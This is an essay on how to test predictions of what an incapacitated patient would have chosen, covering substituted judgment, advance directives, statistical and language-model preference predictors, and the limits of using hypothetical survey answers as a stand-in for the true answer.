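# Validating models of a person's values when that person can never confirm the answer

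## Deciding for a patient who can no longer be asked

When illness or injury leaves adults unable to make their own medical decisions, somebody else has to decide for them. In much of medical law and ethics, that person's task is to choose what the patient would have chosen, which requires a prediction. Relatives usually make this prediction, and since 2007 researchers have also proposed computer models that could help. Any such prediction is hard to check because the only person who could confirm it can no longer answer.

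*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. S, a married woman of 26, collapses in cardiac arrest and survives with a severe brain injury from lack of oxygen. Six months later she has barely improved, and her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient is sometimes awake but shows no awareness. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration, and the doctors ask her family whether to continue it or withdraw it and let her die. S left no written instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

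### Who decides, and by what standard

S lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand a treatment choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Making an unwise choice is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity.

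The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. In its commentary on the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute for US states, the Uniform Law Commission gives the example of someone who cannot understand a treatment's risks but knows she wants her adult child to decide for her. She may have capacity to appoint the child but not to give instructions about the treatment.

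Incapacity is common in hospitals. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked capacity when a key decision was due. In psychiatric wards, the average was around 40 to 45 percent. In *Advance directives, proxy opinions, and treatment restrictions in patients with severe stroke*, physicians judged 49 of 60 patients unable to decide about limits on their treatment, because of reduced consciousness, loss of language, cognitive impairment or a combination of these. Patients entered the study a median of six days after the stroke, and by then 36 of the 49 already had such limits in place. These decisions are often made before anyone can tell how much the patient will recover.

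A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for a patient without capacity. Some patients have appointed one. For the others, the law ranks the possible surrogates, and under the Uniform Law Commission's model act a spouse comes before parents and adult children. If several people of equal rank disagree, the doctor follows the majority. S's husband would therefore decide ahead of her parents if he was available and willing to act, but his rank is not evidence that he is right about S. If a dispute over treatment persists, the American Medical Association advises physicians to consult an ethics committee, whose members will usually know less about the patient than either side does.

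Surrogates work under two standards. One, substituted judgment, requires them to choose what the patient would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces this standard to respect for autonomy: if doctors must defer to a patient's decision while she can make one, then once she can't, they should follow, as best they can, the decision she would have made. The evidence of what she would have decided can be quite indirect. The American Medical Association includes her views about how life should be lived and her attitudes toward sickness and suffering.

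Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient. In practice this has often meant asking what a reasonable person would want and giving weight to general goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of abilities. On the orthodox legal view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surrogates follow a directive if there is one and otherwise use substituted judgment. Under this view, they turn to best interests only when they know too little about the patient's wishes and values, or when the patient never had capacity.

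In England and Wales, by contrast, every decision must be in the person's best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* doesn't define that phrase because, according to its official notes, it has to cover such a wide range of decisions. But the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the choice. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that a prediction of what S would have chosen therefore matters under either system. It carries more weight where substituted judgment comes first.

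### Why written instructions seldom settle the matter

An advance directive is a document in which a person with capacity records wishes about future treatment. Some directives only name a surrogate. Others, often called living wills, give instructions, such as not to prolong life in a persistent vegetative state. S left no such instruction, and her family would have had much less to argue about if she had.

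Most people never write an advance directive. Those who do cannot foresee every situation, and Funer and Hempeler note that directives are often too vague for the decision at hand or do not apply to it. A refusal of "machines", for example, gives little help in deciding on a two-week trial of ventilation after which the patient will probably go home. Partly for this reason, and after critics complained that directives dwell on particular treatments, the Uniform Law Commission redesigned its model form in 2023. It added questions about goals and values, which a surrogate can apply to a situation that nobody expected. *Admission to intensive care*, an article on very old patients, notes that living wills are legally binding on doctors in some countries and only advisory in others.

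A directive that does apply has an authority that no prediction can have. Funer and Hempeler, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, argue that writing a directive is itself a choice, not just evidence of what the writer would choose. Even a very accurate prediction of S's decision is not a decision made by S. I think few defenders of prediction would deny this, since they rank directives first themselves. If it is right, prediction is for patients who left no usable instructions, and these are also the patients whose wishes are hardest to check.

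### Two proposals for predicting the choice

The first proposal was to predict a patient's choice from the preferences of similar people. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, asked whether this could be as accurate as relying on relatives, whose predictions match patients' own survey answers only about two-thirds of the time. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, say severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia in a well-educated older man, and the program would estimate how likely he was to want antibiotics. Their much cruder trial version predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision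 Making for Incapacitated Patients*, formally proposed a patient preference predictor (PPP). They planned a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions, including 10 to 20 treatment scenarios that vary the patient's impairment, the burden of treatment, and the likelihood and duration of each outcome. A statistical model would then link the answers to traits such as age, education and religiousness. It could, for example, use those links to estimate what a 57-year-old woman with a college education would choose if she were unconscious after a head injury and had almost no chance of recovery.

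Critics objected that such a model ignores the patient's own reasons. In reply, Earp and colleagues proposed the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) in 2024. It would use a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers would train the model further on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaire answers, or choices in exercises that require trade-offs between values. A PPP might show that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, while a P4 trained on her own writing might indicate that she would have wanted it. Its designers also want it to estimate how certain she would have been and how much she would have wanted her family involved.

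Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personal version faces a dilemma. If S once wrote to a friend about tube feeding, her family should read that message, with its date and context, and doesn't need a model's paraphrase. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns from its general training and presents them in something like her voice. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word. But Marchegiani gives little attention to a middle case, in which many weak clues point the same way and none of them is a statement about treatment. Relatives often reason from such clues. Whether a language model can do it better has to be tested by experiment, and the experiment needs something to score the model against.

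### Four obstacles to confirming the answer

Suppose that S's husband predicts one choice and a P4 predicts the other. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give four reasons why nobody can be sure which is right:

- There may be no record of what the patient wanted or how she thought about the question.
- Nobody can confirm the answer with her now. Any attitudes she can still express deserve attention, but they may not match the views she held with capacity.
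- If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, or if she never regains capacity, nobody can ask her afterwards.
- If she does recover, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Severe illness can change people's values, in some cases so deeply that one can ask whether this is still the same person.

As Earp and colleagues argue, the difficulty comes with incapacity itself. It exists whether a relative or an algorithm makes the prediction, and whichever legal standard applies.

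The last two obstacles differ in whether the patient may later be able to answer, which matters for testing. A patient who is delirious from an infection may regain capacity within days and can then say what she would have wanted. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires decision-makers to consider whether and when capacity is likely to return, so that a choice that can wait may go back to the patient. A patient who dies, stays unconscious or has a dementia that only gets worse will never be able to answer, and S is almost certainly in this group.

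The treatment decision itself partly determines which patients can later say what they wanted. If S's doctors withdraw nutrition and she dies, no later interview can reveal whether she would have wanted to live. A patient whom doctors keep alive against her earlier wishes may recover and tell them so. Follow-up interviews can therefore catch some cases of unwanted treatment, but no number of them can catch a fatal decision to withhold treatment that the patient wanted.

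### Terms for testing a prediction

The ground truth is the correct answer against which a researcher scores a prediction, such as whether it rained after a forecast of rain. For S, it is the choice she would have made about tube feeding, which nobody knows.

A held-out answer is one that a person has given but the researcher hides from the model. For example, a healthy volunteer might answer questions about 20 treatment scenarios, and the model would see 19 of her answers and predict the other one. The researcher can score this prediction exactly, but only as a prediction of what the volunteer said in the survey.

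Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A volunteer who refuses ventilation in March and accepts it in April, with nothing changed in between, has given an unreliable answer. Predictors can be unreliable too. Earp and colleagues take seriously the criticism of the P4 that a language model's output can shift with the politeness or word choice of the question.

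Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A volunteer may give the same answer every time because she thinks it is the respectable one. Her answers would be reliable but poor evidence of what she would choose in a hospital bed.

Proxy validation means testing a predictor against something checkable that stands in for the missing ground truth. For example, the pilot study that Rid and Wendler planned would compare the PPP's predictions, and those of relatives, with the stated preferences of patients who still have capacity. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that most research on surrogates uses proxy validation because the best test would require patients' preferences at the time of incapacity, which no one can find out.

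Earp and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for certainty and compare the available methods on the same proxy. That is sensible, but a shared proxy can still favor one method. The pilot would score predictions against survey answers, which are also what a PPP learns from, whereas a husband has learned about his wife mostly from living with her. If people choose differently in hospital from how they answer surveys, the PPP could win the comparison by being better at predicting survey answers.

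Testing a predictor on volunteers can also give misleading results. Rid and Wendler worry that people who avoid thinking about incapacity and death may decline to take part in the survey. These people are the least likely to leave a directive, so doctors would most often need a prediction for them. A predictor could therefore score well on the survey's respondents without having been tested on the patients most likely to need it.

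## What a correct prediction would have to match

Writers on substituted judgment are not consistent about what a prediction should match. Earp and colleagues mostly describe the P4's task as finding the preferences a patient held when she was last autonomous, but in the same article they also describe it as predicting what she would choose if she had capacity. For many patients, both descriptions lead to the same treatment. When they don't, a predictor's score depends on which one the researcher had in mind.

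### Four possible targets

Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, argues that the usual question, what the patient would choose if she were competent, leaves most of the imagined situation blank. It does not specify how competent the patient should be, what she believes, or what mood she is in. A surrogate could picture her as she was the last time she had capacity, at the height of her powers, or under better conditions than she ever enjoyed. Four targets matter most for testing predictions:

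- The last preference the patient held with capacity.
- The choice she would make now if capacity returned for a moment. She would know her present condition, and she would be deciding for the time after her capacity went again.
- The choice she would make if fully informed, with accurate beliefs about her illness and the treatments.
- The attitudes she shows now, through words, gestures, pleasure or resistance.

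These can differ greatly, as an invented case shows. Mrs. K, a retired teacher of 82, has dementia, lives in a nursing home and has caught pneumonia. Her doctor can offer comfort care without antibiotics, antibiotic tablets, daily injections from a nurse at the home, or a drip in hospital.

Three years ago, while she still had capacity, Mrs. K told her doctor that if she ever had dementia she wanted no treatment for infections, and she never took that back. If her mind cleared for an hour today, she would find that life with dementia had been better than she feared, and she would want to live. But she would ask for tablets rather than a hospital drip, because her mother once spent two months on a ward with pneumonia and she would expect the same. If the doctor then explained that tablets often fail in cases as severe as hers, and that she would probably be home within a week, she would choose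 the drip. Now she can't follow any of this. She spits out tablets and panics when anyone takes her out of the building, but she cheerfully holds out her arm to the nurse.

| Target | Main evidence | Matching treatment for Mrs. K |
|---|---|---|
| Last preference with capacity | What she told her doctor | Comfort care |
| Choice if capacity returned for a moment | Her values and her life since then | Tablets |
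| Choice if fully informed | The same, plus the medical facts | Drip in hospital |
| Present attitudes | Her behavior | Injections at the home |

A P4 trained on Mrs. K's letters and records from before the dementia would probably predict comfort care, which would match her last preference with capacity but nothing else in the table. A daughter who visits every week might predict the injections, which would match only her mother's present attitudes. We can't say which is the better predictor without first naming the target. If a survey's only question were whether Mrs. K wants antibiotics, three of the four targets would have the same answer, and most of the problem would be hidden. Research on relatives may have a similar flaw. Broström thinks relatives could be better at identifying what a patient would choose under favorable conditions than at predicting her actual answers, and the usual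 studies score them only on her answers.

A researcher who takes a person's last preference as the target still has to decide how late a preference can be and still count. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, point out that doctors do not respect a competent 60-year-old by following the values she held at 30, so a surrogate should ignore values that the patient gave up while competent. But when dementia comes on slowly, a patient's latest view may date from a time when she could barely follow the question. *To Know or Not to Know*, an article on the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, raises the alternative of following an earlier decision, made when she was clearly competent.

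Imagining that a patient has regained capacity raises an old puzzle. If a woman had not had a stroke, she would be competent, but she would also not need stroke treatment, so her family learns nothing from the fact that she would decline it. Some philosophers have tried to repair the standard with possible-worlds semantics, which assesses an "if" statement by considering imagined situations close to the real one. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that this may avoid the puzzle. In practice, the family has to imagine that the woman has had the stroke but can still think clearly.

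Full information does not remove every mistake. Phillips and Wendler describe a patient who always refused injections and who has now lost decision-making capacity and needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused because of a religious view that forbids invasive procedures, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse. If she refused because of a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless, her surrogate has no such reason, even though she would refuse again if she were competent and knew all the facts. Phillips and Wendler conclude that surrogates should promote the life the patient valued for herself and treat her likely choice as evidence of what that life was.

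This makes a prediction harder to test, because the more of her errors a surrogate corrects, the more room he has to replace her with his own idea of a sensible patient. Courts have made this substitution before. Broström recounts that 19th-century judges used substituted judgment to decide whether relatives could have some of the surplus income of people the law called lunatics. The judges sometimes considered what the particular person would have done and sometimes what any reasonable person in that position would have done.

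Present attitudes are the only target researchers can observe directly. S and others in her condition have none, so for them the choice is among the other three targets. A patient with dementia, however, may have many present attitudes to express.

### The contented patient with dementia

The best-known dispute over past and present preferences concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needed such treatment. He argued that her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

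Dworkin's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having good experiences, such as enjoying a garden, and they end when the person can no longer have the experience. Critical interests are in having what one values come true, whether or not one experiences it. A sailor who cares about his wooden boat has an interest in its preservation, so it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Margo's wish to avoid what she saw as the indignity of dementia is a critical interest, so on Dworkin's view it is still hers, although she no longer understands it. She cannot replace it with a new one because she has lost the ability to act from conviction or a sense of self. Dworkin required this broader loss, and not just the inability to make one complicated medical decision, before a person's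 earlier wishes could override her present ones.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, had attacked this kind of reasoning in 1986. She argued that a surrogate's decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no point in serving interests the patient has left behind. Dworkin used the example of the sailor to answer this argument. Dresser also drew on the theory that a person continues to exist only as long as enough of her psychology does. If severe dementia breaks that continuity, the woman who signed the directive has no more authority over Margo than a stranger. Dworkin assumed that the same individual survives, and Phillips and Wendler think that illness hardly ever literally replaces one person with another.

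Dresser's case does not depend on that theory. In *Advance Care Planning*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, she gives three reasons to limit directives about dementia: people face barriers to an informed choice, they are bad at predicting the quality of life with dementia, and following the directives may harm people living with it. If Dresser is right, Margo's directive could perfectly record the last preference she held while she had capacity, yet be a poor guide to what she would have chosen if informed.

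A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family, or about helping others, while being too confused to work out what follows from that. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that these remaining values have authority and that the surrogate's job is to supply the missing reasoning. A predictor built for this purpose would have to combine the patient's current values with reasoning she can no longer do. Neither her old directive nor her present behavior would be enough to test its predictions.

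More data would not end this dispute, because Dworkin could grant that Margo is happy and Dresser could grant that she fully meant her directive without either changing their position. One program might predict that she refused treatment in advance and another that she would accept it cheerfully today, and both would be correct. A researcher who counts only one of these predictions as accurate has taken a side in an ethical argument and should at least say so.

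### Illness that changes what a person values

Unlike dementia, which removes abilities, some illnesses leave a person able to think but change what she cares about. This complicates the idea of a fully informed choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change their core preferences. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. Someone facing such a change cannot judge it by imagining what it will be like, and afterwards she may judge it by different standards.

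In medicine, then, "fully informed" can describe two different people. A doctor can tell a healthy man the survival rates for life on a ventilator, but not what that life would be like for him. A man who has spent a year on one knows what it is like, but the year may have changed his values. If Paul is right, nobody can have both that knowledge and their original values, so a researcher who wants to predict the informed choice has to pick one of these men. The article *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* draws a similar line between predicting a patient's preferences about future health conditions and predicting the preferences of the future person, because a significant minority of patients change their minds unexpectedly.

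A person's answer can change. Hannah Jones, a British girl whose leukemia treatment had damaged her heart, refused a heart transplant in 2008, although her doctors expected her to die without one. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she was glad she had. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, use a case based on hers to ask whether doctors should consider what a young patient would later endorse. They think a confident prediction of regret would be one reason against following a refusal. Other writers hold that a decision only needs to be well informed and well considered when the person makes it, and that people have a right to be wrong.

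Later approval is also an unreliable standard for a prediction to match. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that preferences can reinforce themselves. If a treatment leads people to approve of having had it, their approval is weak evidence that they would have chosen it. They describe a proposed "digital life model", which would simulate how someone's outlook might change, using evidence of how similar people responded to comparable situations. The model would not rely wholly on a person's guesses about her own future, but its designers would have to decide who counts as similar, which is hard when the experience itself changes people.

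### Whether there is anything to predict

So far each target has had an answer, even if nobody could find it out. A more radical argument concludes that for many patients there is no answer:

1. People do not carry ready-made preferences about medical treatments. They construct a preference when they face a choice.
2. This patient never faced this choice while she had capacity.
3. So she never had a preference about it.
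4. A prediction of her preference can be correct only if there is a preference for it to match.
5. So no prediction of her preference can be correct.

The first two premises have some support. Wilkinson and colleagues report the criticism that preferences often develop in response to a situation, and they allow that a patient may form her values partly in a particular conversation with a particular doctor. Phillips and Wendler accept that most incapacitated patients never faced similar circumstances while they were competent.

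But the argument concerns only preferences the patient already had, so at most it rules out using the last preference she held while she had capacity as the target. It doesn't rule out the choice she would make if capacity returned. A sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and a woman who never considered dialysis may still be someone who would refuse it. If a fact about her choice required an earlier preference, her husband could never be right on Monday about how she will answer a new question on Tuesday.

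A defender of the argument can reply that people are less predictable than sugar. Suppose a patient would accept a ventilator if her doctor talked mainly about survival and refuse it if he talked mainly about disability. There are then two facts about what she would choose, one for each conversation, and the phrase "if she were competent" does not determine which one counts. Broström found this gap in the standard, and the argument has force in cases like this one.

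A patient's values settle some treatment choices but not others. A committed Jehovah's Witness who has never needed a blood transfusion would refuse one almost regardless of which doctor asked or how the question was worded, because her faith already settles it. In other cases, Phillips and Wendler argue, a person's values leave several options equally acceptable, as when she picks one of five favorite restaurants. Once she can no longer choose, they see no value for her in guessing which she would have picked. One patient's values may settle whether to take a short course of antibiotics, while another's may leave either choice equally acceptable.

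The physician Robert Truog is closer to the skeptics. He thinks the answer to what a patient would want is almost always "it depends". If it depends on facts such as the prognosis or whether she will be able to talk to her children, a question that specifies those facts may have a definite answer. But more medical detail will not help when the answer depends on how a conversation happens to go.

A good predictor would need some way to report that the patient had no settled view about a choice. An estimate of 50 percent is ambiguous, because she may have had no settled view or the program may have too little information about her. Scoring the estimate against a single recorded answer cannot distinguish these cases.

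### Matching the choice and matching the reasons

Some critics think a prediction can match the patient's choice and still fail to respect her, because of how the predictor arrived at it. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin 2019) discusses Mr. T, an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He cannot speak and has no family or friends. His doctors expect him to die within weeks without a feeding tube and a surgical opening in his windpipe, and within six months even with them. One of the doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and wonders whether to conclude that Mr. T would want both procedures.

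Sharadin's later commentary, *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares such reasoning to criminal sentencing. A judge should consider what disposes this offender to commit another crime, not how often people of his race reoffend. Likewise, Mr. T's doctors should consider only what disposes Mr. T himself to want or refuse the tube.

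Defenders of the PPP reply that this confuses evidence with reasons. The PPP uses race or birthplace as a clue to what a patient would choose, which doesn't imply that the trait causes the preference or that a patient has to choose as his group does. They imagine an unconscious woman who did not want her birthplace to influence decisions about her care. The PPP has a 75 percent chance of matching her choice if it uses her birthplace, and only a 55 percent chance if it doesn't. A surrogate who leaves her birthplace out respects her wish about how the decision is made, but he makes it more likely that she gets a treatment she would have refused. The defenders think autonomy concerns how her own life goes, and that the treatment is part of her life in a way that the surrogate's reasons for choosing it are not.

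They also imagine a game show in which a woman wins a million dollars if she guesses all of her spouse's treatment preferences. They suppose that most people would want their spouse to use whatever method works. The example is less persuasive than the birthplace case, because only the correct answer counts in a game show, and the critics deny that this is true of medicine. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) states that respecting autonomy is more than delivering the right treatment. Broström goes further and suggests that a substituted judgment is mainly an expression of respect for the patient. On that view, a surrogate who sincerely tries to get it right and fails has not wronged the patient, and a program's accuracy would matter mostly because it helps the surrogate try.

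The defenders have the stronger argument about evidence, but a correct prediction can still be a bad guide to treatment, depending on the patient's reasons. Sharadin gives the example of victims of long-term domestic abuse who refuse palliative care because they believe they deserve to suffer. A program that predicted this refusal perfectly would carry the effects of the abuse into the patient's treatment. Sharadin would exclude such beliefs from a predictor, along with trivial facts such as a preference for basketball over football, even if they correlated with treatment choices. He concedes that reasonable people will disagree about what to exclude and how to weigh the rest, and he proposes giving the competing models equal weight.

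Reasons also affect how well a prediction carries over to new circumstances. Suppose a program predicts that Mr. T would accept the feeding tube because of the statistic about race, and a nurse predicts the same because he once told her he wanted to live until his church's anniversary in May. The two predictions get the same score in April. By June the anniversary has passed, so the nurse has a reason to reconsider, but the statistic gives no reason to change the program's prediction. A researcher could detect the difference by changing the details of the scenario and checking which predictions change in the right way.

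Earp and colleagues doubt that surrogates always need the reasons. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full mental recovery, it helps his family to know that, even if they never learn why. They add that a P4 could give reasons, such as an old email in which he wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family could read the email and judge its weight, much as they could with the search tool that Marchegiani prefers. But a language model can also produce a plausible reason that had no part in its prediction, so a correct choice with a convincing explanation does not show that the model has matched the patient's reasons.

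## Hypothetical scenarios as a substitute for the true answer

Researchers cannot ask S what she would have chosen, so they ask people who still have capacity what they would choose in a position like hers. Most of the evidence on how well relatives and programs predict treatment choices comes from such questions. The value of this evidence depends on whether an answer about an imagined illness can substitute for a decision about a real one.

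### How the standard study works

A typical study of relatives has four steps:

1. Researchers recruit pairs. One member, who has capacity, plays the patient, and the other is the person who would probably decide for them.
2. The patient reads about an illness that would take away capacity and about a possible treatment, and says whether he or she would want it.
3. The relative separately reads the same description and predicts the patient's answer. The relative's own opinion of the treatment is not supposed to matter.
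4. The researchers count how often the prediction and the answer match.

Researchers test a program by giving it facts about the patient, such as age, religion or answers to other questions, and checking whether it predicts the patient's withheld answer about the treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues quote a question that two other researchers published in 1995. The respondent imagines that a serious stroke has put her in a coma, that she depends on a machine to breathe, and that some months later her doctor thinks she probably won't wake up. She says what she would have told the doctor if he had asked whether to try to restart her heart should it stop. Her husband predicts her reply. If both answer "don't try", the researchers count his prediction as correct, whatever his reasons.

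A woman in a coma can't tell her doctor anything, so the respondent has to decide when the conversation in the question takes place. She may imagine giving an instruction before the stroke, or somehow seeing her own condition and deciding on the spot. The previous section treated these as different targets, but the study records both answers the same way.

Studies vary in who predicts the patient's answers. Seckler, Meier and colleagues (1991), in *Substituted judgment*, asked chronically ill elderly patients about resuscitation in their current health and with progressive dementia, and had both close relatives and the patients' primary care providers predict the answers. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, used 24 scenarios with 64 families (253 people) to compare one relative's prediction with a whole family's. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy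 of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies with 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. In more than 90 percent of the scenarios, the patient needed the treatment to stay alive.

Survey answers about hypothetical scenarios may be less realistic than hospital records, which show what doctors planned for real patients, but the survey answers come from the person whose values are being modeled. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2 percent of the time, so a predictor that matched those orders would mostly have learned what hospitals do.

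### The inference from survey to bedside

Suppose a woman answers the stroke question with a refusal, and a program predicts it. To conclude that the program has also predicted what she would choose after a real stroke, a researcher needs four premises:

- She understands the scenario, including what the treatment can achieve.
- She foresees what living in the described state would be like for her.
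- She answers as she would choose if the decision were real.
- The real case resembles the described one closely enough for her answer to carry over.

The target determines how much each premise matters. If the target is the last preference the person held while she had capacity, a refusal based on a false belief is still her refusal, and an answer she gave last week may be as close to the target as anyone can get. If the target is the choice she would make if fully informed, the same false belief can make her answer wrong. Survey researchers seldom have to say which target they mean, because they score the predictor against the same answer either way.

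### Mistaken beliefs about resuscitation

Many of these scenarios concern cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency attempt to restart a person's heart and breathing. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) used a national survey of 1,469 adults in Switzerland aged 58 and over, who filled in a paper questionnaire between October 2019 and March 2020. Respondents were asked whether they would wish to be resuscitated if their heart or breathing stopped. They were also asked how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland was to leave hospital alive after CPR outside a hospital, and could choose 0 to 25 percent, 26 to 50, 51 to 75, or 76 to 100.

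The true figure is below 8 percent. Only 9.3 percent of respondents chose the correct band, the lowest, even though it included guesses as high as 25 percent. About 65 percent wanted to be resuscitated. After adjusting for age, sex, education, health and other characteristics, Meier and colleagues found that people who chose the correct band were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR than everyone else. Those who put survival above 50 percent were 22 or 23 points less likely to refuse than those who chose the correct band. Those who guessed 26 to 50 percent were 8 points less likely to refuse, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

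A survey at one point in time can't show that the false belief caused the wish for CPR. Someone who had already decided against CPR may have learned the odds while talking to a doctor about that decision. But Meier and colleagues also cite experiments in which staff told patients the odds before asking whether they wanted CPR, and most then declined. Together, these findings make it likely that many people accept CPR in surveys partly because they think it usually works.

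Some respondents may have been less confused than they appear from the figures. The question about survival was about a 70-year-old outside a hospital, while the question about their own wishes gave no place or cause. A healthy 58-year-old woman could know that the 70-year-old's chances were poor and still reasonably expect better odds for herself.

Researchers have already used these answers to judge AI models. Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, reports that the physician Georg Starke and his team built three models to predict whether people would want CPR, using Swiss respondents' answers to a European survey of people over 50. This appears to be the same survey that Meier and colleagues used. If so, when a respondent wanted CPR because she mistakenly thought most patients survived it, a model was marked correct only if it predicted that she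 wanted CPR.

Putting the correct odds into the scenario would help, but people don't always take in what they are told. *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) cites research in which patients left planning sessions at clinics with serious misconceptions about life-sustaining treatment. Most survey respondents have not discussed the subject with a professional, as these patients had.

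### Adaptation to illness

A person can know every medical fact about a condition and still misjudge what it would be like to live with. *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning* (Sudore and Fried, 2010) reviews evidence that people often can't imagine coping with disability and say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became disabled. Once disabled, they are often more willing to accept treatment, even when it is invasive and offers little benefit. In the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, goes further and says that a year after some devastating injuries, including ones that paralyze all four limbs, people report a better quality of life than they had before. She gives no figures, so her remark doesn't show how common this is.

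Patients don't all adapt in the same way, so researchers can't correct for adaptation by assuming that survey answers contain too many refusals. Sudore and Fried also describe patients who move from wanting a longer life to wanting comfort. Brendel says that people who have lived for years with a progressive disease such as ALS, which gradually destroys the ability to move, often know when they have reached their limit. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated several conditions as equal to or worse than death, including incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others. These patients knew more about illness than healthy volunteers do, though some were presumably judging conditions they had not yet experienced.

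Adaptation matters much more for some scenarios than for others. Nobody adapts to a permanent coma, because a person in a coma doesn't experience it. In the stroke question, the main thing to foresee is the life the woman might have if she unexpectedly woke up. But Mrs. K's life with dementia turned out better than she had feared. A survey taken three years ago would have recorded her fear, and a program that predicted her answer would have been counted as correct.

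Sudore and Fried cite evidence that people predict their preferences better after thinking about how they have adapted to illness so far. A questionnaire could include this exercise, at least for people who have been seriously ill. Healthy respondents would have to reason from the illnesses of friends and relatives.

### Wording and default options

Even someone who understands the illness and would cope with it as she expects may answer differently depending on how the question is worded. Meier and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their survey, which asked people whether they wished to be resuscitated but didn't mention alternatives such as comfort care. Some respondents may have chosen CPR because they thought refusing it meant being abandoned. The survey used only one version of the question, so its results can't show how many people would have answered another version differently.

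Advance directives have a similar problem when they contain a default, an option that applies unless the person picks another. Suppose one hospital's form has comfort care already ticked and another's has life-prolonging treatment ticked. A patient with no strong view might leave either form as it is. A predictor trained on these forms could then predict that people who live near the first hospital prefer comfort care, when the pattern came only from which form they received.

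Morrison, Meier and Arnold list five large trials that found no meaningful differences in patients' use of health care, their quality of life or how well their care matched their goals. One was a randomized trial of default options in directives, with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 outpatient clinics. This result only weakly supports using directives as a standard for predictions, because a default could change what patients choose on the form without changing the care they receive, particularly if doctors seldom act on the form.

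### Vague prognoses and unexpected cases

The doctor in the stroke question thinks recovery "unlikely", which could mean one chance in five or one in a thousand. In another scenario that Shalowitz and colleagues found, it is also uncertain how well the patient would function if she ever woke. This vagueness made it harder to test their rule, which depends on whether the chance of mental recovery is at least 1 percent. Many scenarios gave no percentage, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal if the tone of the description was negative and acceptance if it was positive.

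When a scenario calls recovery "unlikely" without giving a probability, the respondent and her husband each have to supply one. Suppose she takes "unlikely" to mean almost never and refuses treatment, while he takes it to mean one chance in ten and predicts that she would accept. His prediction counts as wrong because they assumed different odds, even though he may know exactly how likely recovery would have to be for her to want treatment.

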